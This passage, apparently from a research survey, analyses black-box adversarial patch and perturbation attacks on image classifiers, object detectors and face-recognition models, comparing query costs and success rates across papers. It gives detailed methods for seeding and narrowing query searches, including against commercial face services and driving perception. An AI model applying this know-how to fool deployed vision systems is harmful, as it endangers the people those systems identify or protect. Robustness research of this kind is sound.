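| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet18 | 4 | 34 | 74 |
| SVHN, ResNet34 | 3 | 33 | 70 |
| STL-10 (photos), GoogleNet | 12 | 35 | 58 |
| STL-10, DenseNet121 | 3 | 21 | 60 |

On German traffic signs, HardBeat exceeded a 90% success rate for 156 of the 1,806 class pairs on one model and 70 pairs on another. These counts are usually at least twice those of the other attacks that Tao and colleagues adapted to the task. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, HardBeat exceeded 50% for 25 pairs, compared with 9 for the random search of Croce and colleagues when it was limited to labels. Still, most pairs stayed below 50% on every model.

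Success rose with the query budget, at least for the pairs that finished above 80% on that ResNet18, the only ones Tao and colleagues plotted. Half of these pairs had passed 70% after 10,000 queries, while frog to dog was at 60% after 25,000 and reached 95% after 50,000. For some other pairs, success stayed near zero. None of the random noise produced the target label, so the search had no feedback to guide it, and guiding it with a picture of the target class didn't help much. A white-box attack also had limited success on these pairs, which suggests that the models are harder to fool there and that missing feedback is only part of the problem. More queries or a larger patch might help, but the researchers didn't test this on the failed pairs.

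### PatchBandit and two ways of counting

MohajerAnsari and colleagues built PatchBandit (June 2026), an image-specific attack on object detectors that uses score feedback. It lays a grid of positions over the picture and describes each by four features, such as the local texture and how much the patch would overlap the nearest object. A linear model predicts from these features how far a patch in that position would lower the detector's confidence. In each round, the attack draws the model's weights at random from the values that still seem plausible and picks the position with the best prediction. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries promising positions often but still tests uncertain ones.

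The attack then tries several noisy versions of the patch at that position, which lets it estimate a gradient without the pairs, and moves the patch towards the versions that lowered the confidence most.

PatchBandit suppressed the original top object in 77.5% of pictures on YOLOv5 and 89.7% on Faster R-CNN, both convolutional detectors, and in 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. The median patch covered 8.3% of the picture on YOLOv5 and 0.9% on Faster R-CNN. Removing the features raised success on YOLOv5 slightly, to 78.9%. On Faster R-CNN, success hardly changed without them, but the median number of queries doubled from 177 to 353.

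The paper gives two medians for the same YOLOv5 result, 1,079 queries in the main results and 49 "calls" in the comparison with fixed-size patches. The two numbers agree if 49 is the number of rounds, each round uses 22 detector queries, and one more query goes to the clean picture (49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079). The same formula fits the figures for Faster R-CNN (8 × 22 + 1 = 177) and for a fixed 160-pixel patch on YOLOv5 (6 × 22 + 1 = 133). MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the match is too regular to be chance.

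The attack therefore uses 1,079 queries. The paper claims more than three orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier detector attack that used about 110,000, but that is true only if the count is 49. With 1,079, the reduction is about a hundredfold, and the earlier attack made a universal patch, which is a harder task. For YOLOS, both tables give 290, which doesn't fit the formula. That figure probably counts rounds, in which case the attack uses about 6,400 queries.

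An attacker can reduce the number of queries by changing how the patch size is set. A version that enlarges the patch sooner needed 529 queries on YOLOv5 and succeeded just as often. The fixed 160-pixel patch needed only 133 queries, but it covered 14.8% of the picture and had a success rate of 71.1%.

### What the search costs

Critics of query-only attacks point to the number of requests they need. At 20 requests a minute, the free-tier limit given earlier for one commercial face service, sending the three million pictures used to make one universal Patch-RS patch would take 104 days. HardBeat's 50,000 queries would take about 42 hours. Image-specific Patch-RS is much faster for each picture, taking about 21 minutes for the median untargeted attack on VGG and 12 hours for the median targeted one.

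An attacker has to run the query search for a universal patch only once, which makes the queries easier to justify for a sticker that stays in place for months. This argument is weaker if the owner retrains or replaces the model, because the patch was fitted to the old model and may not work on the new one. An attacker with few queries can also still run the search and accept a less optimized patch. HardBeat, for example, ran against two commercial services with only 240 queries.

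## The case for starting the search from a surrogate-trained patch

In a seeded search, an attacker whose transferred patch fails keeps it as a starting point, called the seed, and improves it with queries.

The argument for starting from a surrogate-trained patch is that it can fail to fool the victim and still be a better start than noise. Suppose the victim's margin on a clean picture is 0.92. Noise in the patch area might lower it to 0.88, and a surrogate-trained patch might lower it to 0.30. Neither fools the victim, because the margin is still positive, but a search from the second patch has less margin left to remove. A low starting margin doesn't guarantee success, though, because the search gets stuck if every small change to the seed makes the attack worse. Testing the claim requires running the same search from both starts and comparing success rates and query counts.

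In their survey, Suya and colleagues call this warm starting. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that make faint changes to the whole image, and only one of the experiments below uses patches throughout.

### The Hybrid Batch Attacks algorithm

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested three ways of combining surrogates with queries. Only starting the query attack from a picture altered to fool surrogates, rather than from the unaltered picture, helped on every kind of data they tried. They reasoned that models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, so an altered picture that doesn't cross the victim's boundary has probably still moved closer to it. Retraining the surrogates on the victim's answers and steering the search with surrogate gradients did less well.

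The algorithm handles one picture at a time:

1. Alter the picture with 100 gradient steps on the surrogates' combined loss.
2. Send the result to the victim. If it works, the attack on this picture ends after one query.
3. If it fails, run an ordinary query attack that starts from the altered picture. The total change must still stay within the allowed distance of the original picture.
4. Optionally, use the victim's answers to retrain the surrogates before the next picture.

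Suya and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10, and 100 from ImageNet. Each attack targeted the class to which the victim model gave the lowest probability. On ImageNet, the victim was a DenseNet and the surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19. AutoZOOM and NES are query attacks that estimate gradients from random changes to the picture, and the plain version of each starts from the unaltered picture. The query counts in the table are averages per success.

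| Data | Query attack | Seeds that work at once | Success: plain / seeded | Cost: plain / seeded | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% / 98.9% | 1,610 / 282 | 82% |
| MNIST | NES | 62.8% | 77.5% / 89.2% | 3,284 / 1,000 | 70% |
| CIFAR10 | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% / 98.2% | 1,203 / 276 | 77% |
| CIFAR10 | NES | 63.6% | 98.8% / 99.8% | 1,091 / 340 | 69% |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% / 98.0% | 44,354 / 30,089 | 32% |
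| ImageNet | NES | 3.4% | 100% / 100% | 18,797 / 14,430 | 23% |

The paper's headline saving of over 75% of queries on MNIST and CIFAR10 holds for AutoZOOM, but NES saves about 70%. On ImageNet, seeded attacks succeeded on nearly every image, although only 3.4% of the seeds worked immediately. The query attacks without seeds already succeeded close to 100% of the time there, so seeding mainly saves queries. The saving is given in the text as a third or more on all of these models, which is slightly too high for ImageNet. The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, but the averages are well above that, so the real limit must have been higher.

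All of these attacks make small changes to the whole picture. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, no pixel value could change by more than 5% of its range, so the seed was always close to the original picture. A patch can take any colour, so a random patch may start much further from a working one. A seed could therefore help more in a patch search, but these experiments didn't test patches.

### Where the saving comes from

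Let p be the transfer rate and r the average number of further queries for a picture whose seed fails. Testing the seed always costs one query. With probability p the attack ends there, and otherwise it takes r more queries. The expected cost per picture is therefore

p * 1 + (1 - p) * (1 + r) = 1 + (1 - p) * r

The measured query counts fit this formula. For NES on ImageNet, p is 0.034 and r is 14,939, so the formula gives 14,432 queries per picture, and the paper reports 14,430. For NES on CIFAR10, the formula gives 341 and the paper reports 339. When a search fails for many pictures, r must include the queries used on those failures.

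A transfer rate of 3.4% can't save many queries by itself. On ImageNet, the plain NES attack needed an average of 19,030 queries for the pictures whose seeds failed. If the failed seeds had been no better as starting points than the unaltered pictures, r would have stayed at 19,030 and the overall average would have been 18,384, 2% below the plain attack's 18,797. The actual average was 14,430. Only about 410 of the 4,367 queries saved per picture came from seeds that worked at once, and the other 90% came from a lower r. This is the best evidence in the paper that failed seeds are useful.

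On CIFAR10, where p is 0.636, the same calculation gives about two thirds of the NES saving to seeds that worked at once and one third to better starts. The pictures whose seeds worked were also easier to attack. The plain attack needed 1,632 queries per success on the pictures whose seeds failed, compared with 1,091 over all pictures.

The attacker risks little by trying a seed, because testing it takes one query. A seed does harm only if it lengthens the rest of the search. On MNIST, Suya and colleagues found that the unaltered image was the better starting point for at most 28 of 1,000 images.

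The worst case was a CIFAR10 model trained to resist attacks. The seed was the worse start for 269 of 1,000 pictures, and it saved only 3.8% of queries on untargeted attacks with AutoZOOM and 0.7% with NES. When Suya and colleagues replaced the surrogates with two models trained in a similar way to the victim, the transfer rate rose from 10.1% to 40.7% and the savings rose to 20.5% and 32.1%. So the seed helps much less when the surrogates are trained differently from the victim, and an attacker may not know how the victim was trained.

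### Attacking easy pictures first

The query stage takes many more queries for some pictures than for others. On ImageNet, among the pictures whose seeds failed, the 10% that needed the fewest queries took 1,522 each with NES, about a tenth of the average. An attacker who needs only a few successes from a large pool can save queries by finding these pictures first.

Suya and colleagues order the pictures in two phases. They first sort them by how many surrogates each seed fools and how few gradient steps that took, then test every seed once on the victim in that order. In the second phase, they run the query attack on the remaining pictures in order of the victim's loss on each seed, starting with the lowest. They already know these losses from the first query.

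With AutoZOOM on ImageNet, prioritizing which pictures to attack reduced the queries needed to fool the victim model on ten of the 100 pictures to 78,844, from 285,855 when the pictures were attacked one at a time in random order. A perfect ordering, which would require knowing in advance how many queries each picture needs, would have taken 34,949.

The two-phase method needed 28 queries for its first success, while the random order needed 15,046. The reduction came from testing all the seeds before refining any of them, and sorting had little to do with it. If three seeds out of 100 work, an attacker who tests them in random order finds the first after about 25 queries on average, because (100 + 1) / (3 + 1) is about 25. Sorting did help on the attack-resistant CIFAR10 model. The first ten successes out of 1,000 pictures took 24,054 queries when each attack ran to its end. Testing each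 seed once took about 101 queries in random order and 20 in sorted order.

An attacker making image-specific patches could use the same two phases. A universal patch needs only one search, so there are no images to sort, but an attacker who will accept any wrong answer could sort the target classes instead. Patch-RS did far better on some target classes than on others, so the choice of class can matter more than the choice of starting patch. Testing one seed per class before starting the search would take very few queries.

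### A direct test with patches

Wei and colleagues compared a seeded patch search with a random start on the face-recognition model FaceNet, using a 25 by 30 pixel patch. They made the seed with their small-space search, with three other face models as surrogates. They then fixed the patch's position and refined its pixels by estimating gradients from FaceNet's scores. The query counts are averages per successful attack.

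| Attack | Dodging: success | Dodging: queries | Impersonation: success | Impersonation: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, then refinement | 65.79% | 1,972 | 50.52% | 2,874 |
| Seed, then refinement | 97.73% | 834 | 87.37% | 1,311 |
| Seed alone | 96.65% | 11 | 72.83% | 27 |

The seeded search beat the random start by 32 points for dodging and 37 points for impersonation, with fewer than half the queries. But for dodging, nearly all of that success came from the seed. Refinement added 1.08 points with 823 more queries, about 760 queries per point. For impersonation, it added 14.54 points with 1,284 more queries, about 88 per point. Refinement is therefore hard to justify for dodging FaceNet but useful for impersonation.

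An attacker could probably refine the seed with far fewer queries than the averages in the table. The combined attack averaged 834 queries per face for dodging. If the researchers had refined only the faces on which the seed failed, each of those would have taken at least 24,000 queries, which isn't plausible when a search from a random start averages about 2,000. Either the refinement also ran on faces where the seed already worked, or the seed in the combined attack was weaker than the one tested alone. An attacker who stops as soon as the seed works has to refine only the failures. If each failure took as many refinement queries as the average in the table, the attack would need 11 + 0.0335 × 823, or about 39 queries per face for dodging, and 27 + 0.2717 × 1,284, or about 376, for impersonation. The real numbers would be higher, because the faces on which the seed fails are the harder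 ones.

Making the seed took 11 and 27 queries, so this doesn't test a patch made without any contact with the victim. Wei and colleagues don't say whether the totals of 834 and 1,311 include those queries, but they would change the totals by about 2% at most. More importantly, they don't report refining a patch made from surrogates alone. Their test shows that a patch already fitted to the victim is a good start, which is a weaker claim than the one at the beginning of this section.

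The comparison also changes both the patch's position and its pattern. The random-start results are identical to those of an attack elsewhere in the paper that keeps the patch in a fixed place, so the seed brought a better position as well as a better pattern. Wei and colleagues also ran an attack with no surrogate that uses queries to search for position and pattern, alternating between the two. It reached 76.82% for dodging and 55.69% for impersonation, 11 and 5 points above the fixed-position attack. Position may therefore explain about a third of the seeded search's advantage for dodging and a seventh for impersonation, but this is only a rough guide because the attacks differ in other ways too.

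FaceNet was the easiest of the open models to attack. The seed alone reached 72.09% for dodging on ArcFace50 and 62.50% on CosFace50, which leaves much more room for refinement than on FaceNet. However, the paper gives no combined results for these two models.

### Keeping the seed's pixels adjustable

A good surrogate-trained patch can be a bad start for gradient estimation if its pixels are close to pure black or full brightness. The method that Wei and colleagues use for refinement doesn't change a pixel value x directly. It changes another number, φ, and computes the pixel from it:

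x = (1 + tanh φ) / 2

The tanh function flattens out at both ends, so x always stays between 0 and 1 whatever value φ takes. The slope, which is how much x moves when φ changes slightly, is

(1 - tanh² φ) / 2 = 2x(1 - x)

The slope of x with respect to φ is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) and about 0.02 for a bright one at x = 0.99. If the attacker changes φ by 0.1 to see how the victim's score responds, the mid-grey pixel moves by about 13 levels out of 255 and the bright one by about half a level, which can disappear when the image is rounded to whole levels. The score then barely changes, and the attacker learns nothing about that pixel. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite φ.

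To avoid this, Wei and colleagues add the average slope over the patch's pixels, multiplied by a constant, to the loss that they use to make the seed. Maximising the new loss makes the patch fool the surrogates and keeps its pixels away from the flat ends. They then convert the finished seed to φ values and estimate gradients by slightly raising and lowering the selected pixels' values, with one query for each direction.

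The constraint probably has a drawback. Extreme colours often make strong patches, which is why Patch-RS uses only those, so a seed that avoids them may transfer less well. Wei and colleagues don't report how well the constrained seed does on its own.

Random search doesn't need the constraint, because it replaces a block's colour without using a slope. Seeding causes a different problem here, because Patch-RS begins with such large squares that each early proposal would overwrite about 40% of a 20 by 20 seed. The search would reject most of these changes and keep the seed, but it would waste queries on them. An attacker who seeds Patch-RS would probably do better to skip to the smaller squares.

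### Starts cut from photographs

A surrogate can also supply a starting point that has not been trained. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) builds one from photographs of the target class, for a targeted attack that makes faint changes to an image and uses only the model's predicted labels. Such attacks usually start from a whole picture of the target class, which differs so much from the original image that the search takes many queries.

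Diehl and colleagues use a surrogate to map which pixels in a target-class photograph matter most for its label, such as those of a lion's face. They smooth this map heavily so that it covers whole features rather than scattered pixels that only the surrogate relies on. They cut out the region, scale and shift it at random, and blend it into the picture under attack. They make 50 candidates this way and try them on the victim, starting with the one that changes the original picture least. The first one that the victim labels as the target class becomes the start of the search, usually within ten queries. The search then concentrates on the pixels that differ from the original, which makes the search space much smaller.

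The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the victim model and Inception-ResNet as the surrogate. The table shows the share of images on which the attack had reduced the change below a fixed limit. The query counts include the queries used to find the starting point.

| Start | 500 queries | 2,500 queries | 15,000 queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest picture of the target class | 4% | 25% | 80% | 5,485 |
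| Copy and paste | 29% | 63% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Copy and paste, search settings tuned | 32% | 74% | 96% | 1,028 |

Starting from the surrogate-trained patch cut the median by 72% with the search unchanged. Tuning the search for this starting point raised the reduction to 81%, but part of the 81% may come from the tuning itself, since the researchers didn't tune the search for the old starting point. The advantage shrank from 38 points at 2,500 queries to 10 points at 15,000.

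The result is weaker evidence about patches than the method's name suggests, because the attack starts from a pasted region but ends as a faint change. Diehl and colleagues considered starting from a trained adversarial patch like the one made by Brown and colleagues, but rejected it because it is too visible and they wanted to hide the change. That objection doesn't apply to an attacker who wants a patch. Diehl and colleagues also suggest making an adversarial patch first and then using a query attack to camouflage it.

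It is also unclear whether pasting in a photograph of the target class counts as an attack. Diehl and colleagues argue that if a picture visibly contains both a car and a dog, the label "dog" isn't really a mistake. Such a photograph doesn't always work as a small patch either, since it did little for the class pairs on which HardBeat was stuck.

A newer paper, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), compares a surrogate-made start with a random one in the same search. The search looks for the direction in which the smallest change to a picture gives a wrong label. It starts either from the best of 100 random directions or from an attack on a surrogate. Either way, it also uses the surrogate's gradients along the way, so only the start differs. The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool the victim in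 untargeted attacks, where smaller is better, for two versions of the search, Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT.

| Search and victim | Random start: 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Surrogate start: 2,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-OPT, Inception-v4 | 18.1 / 4.0 | 12.2 / 4.5 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, Inception-v4 | 42.4 / 5.8 | 15.3 / 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT, ViT | 22.7 / 5.2 | 17.8 / 5.0 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, ViT | 28.0 / 4.9 | 18.4 / 4.3 |

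The surrogate start was clearly better at 2,000 queries in all four cases. By 10,000 queries the advantage had shrunk, and for Prior-OPT on Inception-v4 it had reversed, probably because the surrogate's direction leads the search to a good solution quickly but not always to the best one. An attacker with many queries could therefore do slightly worse with a seed, although this test again concerns faint changes.

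### Seeded universal patches

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a universal patch on surrogates and then refine it with queries to the victim, though several recent papers come close. MohajerAnsari and colleagues refine image-specific patches with queries, and Kumar and colleagues searched for universal patches in 2024, but both start from random patches. Kaznacheev and colleagues work in the opposite order and query only the surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* seeds its search with a universal pattern, but that pattern is a faint change to the whole image.

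Other recent patch attacks use surrogates without a query search over the patch. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses patches carried by pedestrians to fool self-driving cars. The attacker starts with a plain grey patch or a chosen picture and trains it on a surrogate until the surrogate detects the patch as a stop sign. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) tests patches that transfer from one object detector to another. It also tests an attack in which the attacker queries the victim to train a copy, then makes the patch on that copy.

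The transferred universal patches that Croce and colleagues tested fooled VGG on at most 3.3% of images. Such a patch is nearly useless by itself, but it might still be a good starting point for a search with score feedback, because it may already have lowered the margin on many images that it doesn't yet fool.

With label feedback, the seed could help by giving the search a nonzero success rate to measure, which HardBeat lacked on the class pairs where it got stuck. A patch that works on 3.3% of pictures has about a 63% chance of fooling at least one picture in a batch of thirty. If it does, the search could distinguish better patches from worse ones at the start.

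Trying several seeds would also take few queries. Testing ten patches from different surrogates on thirty pictures each would take 300 queries to the victim, compared with three million for one full Patch-RS search for a universal patch. The attacker would keep the best seed, or start from random blocks if no seed beat a random patch. A fair test would also give the search without a surrogate its best starting pattern. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* points out that Patch-RS already starts from a pattern designed for patches, so plain noise would be too easy a baseline.

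## The case for searching a small space built from surrogate models

A seeded search starts from a good patch but still uses queries to change thousands of pixel values. A small-space search uses them only to tune a few controls. The attacker picks a setting c of those controls, the surrogates turn it into a patch M(c), and the victim's score for the patched picture shows how good the setting was. The search is then

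choose c to maximise R(M(c))

where R is a reward that rises as the victim's answer moves towards the one the attacker wants.

A search with fewer controls has fewer slopes to measure. A face patch of 25 by 30 pixels has 2,250 colour values, so measuring every slope once takes 2,251 queries, while a search with six controls needs only seven. The candidates are also better than those of a pixel search, because each one comes from an attack on the surrogates. A pixel search that starts from noise uses many of its queries on patches that would fool no model.

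### How Wei and colleagues choose the controls

Wei and colleagues tune the patch's position together with the surrogate weights and the step size because they found, on 1,000 face photos, that a pattern's effect depends on its position. A pattern optimised beside the eye came to look like an eye, and one optimised on an eyebrow changed the eyebrow's shape. Each pattern worked only near the place it was made for, and the victim model's confidence in the wrong identity fell as the patch moved away. An attacker who found a good pattern first and a good position afterwards would miss most combinations, so the attack computes a new pattern for every position it tries.

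The attack handles one face at a time:

1. A neural network takes the face photo and outputs one map per surrogate, each the size of the photo. The network starts with random parameters and needs no training beforehand.
2. The maps give a probability for every possible position, excluding those that would cover the eyes, nose or mouth. The average value of each map sets the likely weight of that surrogate, and a further layer gives probabilities for 20 step sizes from 0.01 to 0.2.
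3. The attacker draws five settings from these probabilities. For each one, the surrogates make a patch in 150 gradient steps, using the weighted loss and momentum described earlier, and the attacker sends the patched photo to the victim.
4. The reward is the victim's confidence in the target person for impersonation, or one minus its confidence in the true person for dodging.
5. The attacker updates the network so that settings with high rewards become more likely, then returns to step 2. The attack stops when a patch works or after 50 rounds.

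The update in step 5 is a standard reinforcement-learning rule:

change in network = 0.001 * average over the five settings of (R * gradient of the log-probability of the setting)

A reward of 0.8 pushes the network towards a setting four times as strongly as a reward of 0.2. The attack uses at most 5 × 50 = 250 queries in total.

### Results on open face models

The table shows results for four face-recognition models that anyone can download. Each victim model had to pick the right person from a database of 5,752. For the ensemble columns, the other three models served as surrogates. The query counts are averages per successful attack.

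| Victim | Dodging: best single surrogate | Dodging: three surrogates | Impersonation: best single surrogate | Impersonation: three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 89.37% / 14 | 96.65% / 11 | 59.21% / 31 | 72.83% / 27 |
| ArcFace34 | 61.05% / 16 | 72.86% / 18 | 43.40% / 55 | 50.28% / 66 |
| ArcFace50 | 60.51% / 23 | 72.09% / 27 | 39.62% / 47 | 49.50% / 36 |
| CosFace50 | 33.45% / 45 | 62.50% / 23 | 28.31% / 69 | 40.08% / 77 |

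Attacks that search without surrogates use far more queries. TPA, the older attack that chooses textures from a prepared collection, reached 94.54% for dodging FaceNet with 1,204 queries and 61.43% for dodging CosFace50 with 1,632. The small-space search did slightly better on both with about 1% of the queries.

The results depend heavily on the surrogates. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, dodging succeeded on 11% to 17% of faces against the other three victim models. The ensemble helped most on CosFace50, where it nearly doubled the success rate of the best single surrogate. CosFace50 and ArcFace50 use the same underlying network, and each was the other's best single surrogate for dodging.

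Wei and colleagues also added the controls one at a time. When queries chose only the position, with equal weights and a step size fixed at 0.1, success averaged 69.80%. This must be a dodging average, because the full method reaches only 65.61% averaged over dodging and impersonation. For dodging alone, the full method averages 76% or 77%, depending on whether ArcFace34 is included, so the weights and step size together add six or seven points. Most of that gain comes from the weights, and the query counts hardly change. The ablation has no version with a fixed position, so it doesn't measure how much the position search adds.

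It also doesn't compare the learned probabilities with random draws. Attacks on FaceNet take 11 queries on average, which is two rounds of five plus one, so the network has had only about two updates when a typical attack succeeds. Much of the success there may come from trying several varied patches, with little learning involved. On the harder victims, the search runs longer and learning has more time to matter. The final positions were also similar across the three victims for which the researchers counted them, with 81% to 83% of the patches on the forehead or between the eyebrows. An attacker could probably save some queries by drawing from those areas first.

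The method also works on traffic signs, not just faces. With YOLOv4 and YOLOv3 as surrogates, a 30 by 15 patch on the signs was tested against NanoDet, a small detector that runs on phones. The attack succeeded in 68.57% of untargeted attempts with 36 queries and 45.62% of targeted attempts with 45 queries.

### BASES: searching only the weights

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, searched only over the weight given to each surrogate. Their attack, BASES, faintly changes the whole image, moving no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255, so there is no patch position to choose. In most tests it uses 20 ImageNet classifiers as surrogates.

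The attacker starts with a weight of 0.05 for each surrogate and sends the resulting picture to the victim. If that fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, raises its weight by 0.005 in one copy of the list of weights and lowers it by 0.005 in another, and rescales both lists so that each sums to one. The attacker then uses the surrogates to compute a new picture from each list, queries the victim with both pictures, keeps the list that gave the lower loss and moves on to the next surrogate.

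The next table compares the targeted success of BASES with that of three other attacks. GFCS changes the picture along the gradient of one surrogate at a time, and TREMBA, explained below, searches a space learned from surrogates. The seeded search starts from the equal-weight picture and continues with Square Attack, a random search that changes square blocks of pixels. BASES had a limit of 50 queries, and the others had a limit of 500.

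| Attack | Numbers searched | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 20 | 95.9% / 3.0 | 99.4% / 1.8 | 99.7% / 1.8 |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2% / 92 | 90.5% / 70 | 85.1% / 100 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1% / 101 | 95.2% / 76 | 92.9% / 86 |
| Seeded search | every pixel | 64.7% / 34.1 | 83.8% / 24.5 | 84.3% / 24.7 |

The comparison somewhat favours BASES over TREMBA, because TREMBA's generators learned from only four surrogates, while GFCS and BASES used the same 20. The averages for BASES also include many pictures that needed no search. On VGG-19, the equal-weight picture worked 54% of the time, and the search raised this to 96%. The average of 3.0 queries fits these numbers only if it covers successful attacks alone, in which case the pictures that needed a search took roughly 5.6 queries each, or two to three changes of weight. The choice of target made little difference.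 On DenseNet-121, BASES still succeeded 97% of the time when the target was the class the victim model ranked least likely.

The attacker can make each query picture quickly on their own computer. With 20 surrogates, this took about 18 seconds on a graphics card from 2018, compared with 2.4 seconds for four surrogates. A universal patch would take much more computation, since each new setting would require training another patch over many photographs and positions. None of the experiments with surrogate-built spaces in this section makes a universal patch.

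BASES needs scores to compare weightings. When the victim returns only a label, Cai and colleagues run the weight search on VGG-19, which they can query freely, and save the image from each step. They then send these images to the victim in order until one works. The attacker uses the victim's labels only to decide when to stop, so this variant is closer to a transfer attack with several attempts than to a search.

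The attack succeeded almost every time on five of the six victims, using 100 images. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L-16, it succeeded on 18% of images at the first attempt and on 63% by the end of the sequence. Nineteen of the 20 surrogates were convolutional networks and the other was a smaller vision transformer. The 63% is probably below what the weight space could achieve, because VGG-19 guided the search and its feedback did not favor shifting weight to the transformer. Scores from ViT-L-16 might have caused that shift, but the main score-based tests used only convolutional victims.

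### Object detectors and segmentation models

Equal weights are a poor start when the surrogates measure their losses on different scales. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, ran into this when they extended BASES to object detectors and to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The loss of the detector YOLOv3 was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so the combined gradient mostly attacked YOLOv3. They correct for this by giving surrogate i the weight

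a_i = (L_1 + L_2 + ... + L_n) / (n * L_i)

before any queries. If two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total. The queries then adjust the weights one at a time, as in BASES.

They tested both steps with two surrogates, five queries and faint changes of up to 10 out of 255. The goal was to make the victim detect a chosen object in place of a real one. Averaged over five victim detectors, success was 10% with neither step, 24% with the weight search alone, 28% with the rescaling alone and 49% with both. The rescaling, which uses no queries, helped slightly more than the search on its own, and the search helped more after the rescaling.

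DETR, a transformer, was the hardest victim, at 29.0%. Adding three surrogates raised this to 53.2%, although none was a transformer. With these surrogates, the other four victims were at 68% to 78%.

For segmentation, the attack tried to relabel the largest region of a street scene as an unlikely class. All five surrogates used ResNet-50 to extract features. On two victims that also used ResNet-50, the share of mislabeled pixels rose from about 52% without a search to 93% and 89% after 20 queries. On two victims that used the deeper ResNet-101, the share rose from 24% to about 69% on one and from 16% to about 70% on the other.

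### TREMBA: a space learned from a surrogate

The weights of an ensemble give only coarse control, since each one changes the whole image. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) instead trains a network to produce a space of attacks. Its method, TREMBA, also makes faint changes to the whole image.

The network has two parts. An encoder E compresses a picture x into a short list of numbers z, called an embedding, and a decoder D expands z into a change to the picture:

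change = e * tanh(D(z))

The largest change allowed to any pixel is e, and tanh keeps the change within that limit. The attacker trains both parts once, before attacking the victim, using many pictures so that adding the change fools the surrogate.

To attack a new picture, the attacker starts from z = E(x) and keeps the decoder fixed. At each step, the attacker adds random noise to z in several ways, decodes each version, queries the victim with the resulting pictures and moves z towards the versions that lowered the loss. The query-only attacks use the same kind of gradient estimation, but on the pixels instead of z. Nearly every z the search tries gives a change that would probably fool the surrogate, and Huang and Zhang expect such patterns to fool other models more often than noise does. *Back in Black* (2021), an independent comparison of black-box attacks, also attributes TREMBA's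 lower query counts to its search space.

The table gives results for untargeted attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a limit of 50,000 queries. NES estimates gradients over the pixels, and the seeded version starts from an image made on the surrogate. AutoZOOM also searches a compressed space, but its autoencoder learns only to reproduce images.

| Attack | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
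|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97.88% / 4,380 | 90.32% / 5,428 | 99.98% / 1,183 |
| Seeded NES | 98.65% / 2,113 | 90.22% / 4,691 | 99.99% / 818 |
| AutoZOOM | 93.39% / 5,874 | 91.21% / 2,645 | 99.69% / 823 |
| TREMBA | 98.00% / 1,064 | 92.63% / 1,359 | 99.75% / 470 |

TREMBA used about half as many queries as the best alternative on each victim. AutoZOOM did better than plain NES on two victims but worse on ConvNet1, so compression alone does not reliably help. The surrogate makes the compressed space useful. On ConvNet1 and FCNet, though, the seeded pixel search had a slightly higher final success rate than TREMBA.

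For targeted attacks, TREMBA needs a separate encoder and decoder for each target class. Cai and colleagues therefore tested it on only six of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. BASES can switch targets without new training.

### Searching the latent space of an image generator

An image generator, like the one in GenAP, also turns a short list of numbers into pixels, so searching over that list is much like TREMBA's search. But the generator learned what photographs look like, not which patterns fool a classifier, as TREMBA's decoder did. Most of its outputs are therefore ordinary pictures that fool no classifier, and the attacker has to use queries to find the few that do.

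Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, search this kind of space for universal patches that stop detectors from finding people. They use BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that makes an image from 120 numbers. In each round, the attacker makes up to 110 copies of the numbers with different random noise added, generates a patch from each copy and pastes it onto the people in the training photographs. The attacker then uses the detector's confidence to decide how to change the numbers. They also use a ResNet-50 classifier, but only to keep the patch looking like a chosen kind of object, so the attack still counts as query-only.

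The limit was 110,000 queries, with each candidate patch counted as one query no matter how many photographs it was tried on. The table shows average precision, a measure of how reliably the detectors find people. Lower scores are better for the attacker, and each row shows the best result from the settings tried.

| Search | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
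| No patch | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Pixels, gradient estimation | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Pixels, *Sparse-RS* | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Generator, random search | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
| Generator, gradient estimation | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |

The best search over the generator beat the pixel searches on all five detectors. Lapid and colleagues ran the generator search with eight settings and *Sparse-RS* with one, but even the worst of the eight beat *Sparse-RS* on every detector. A small space can therefore help without a surrogate. The search was still long, with a budget hundreds of times the 250 queries that Wei and colleagues allow, although a universal patch is also harder to find.

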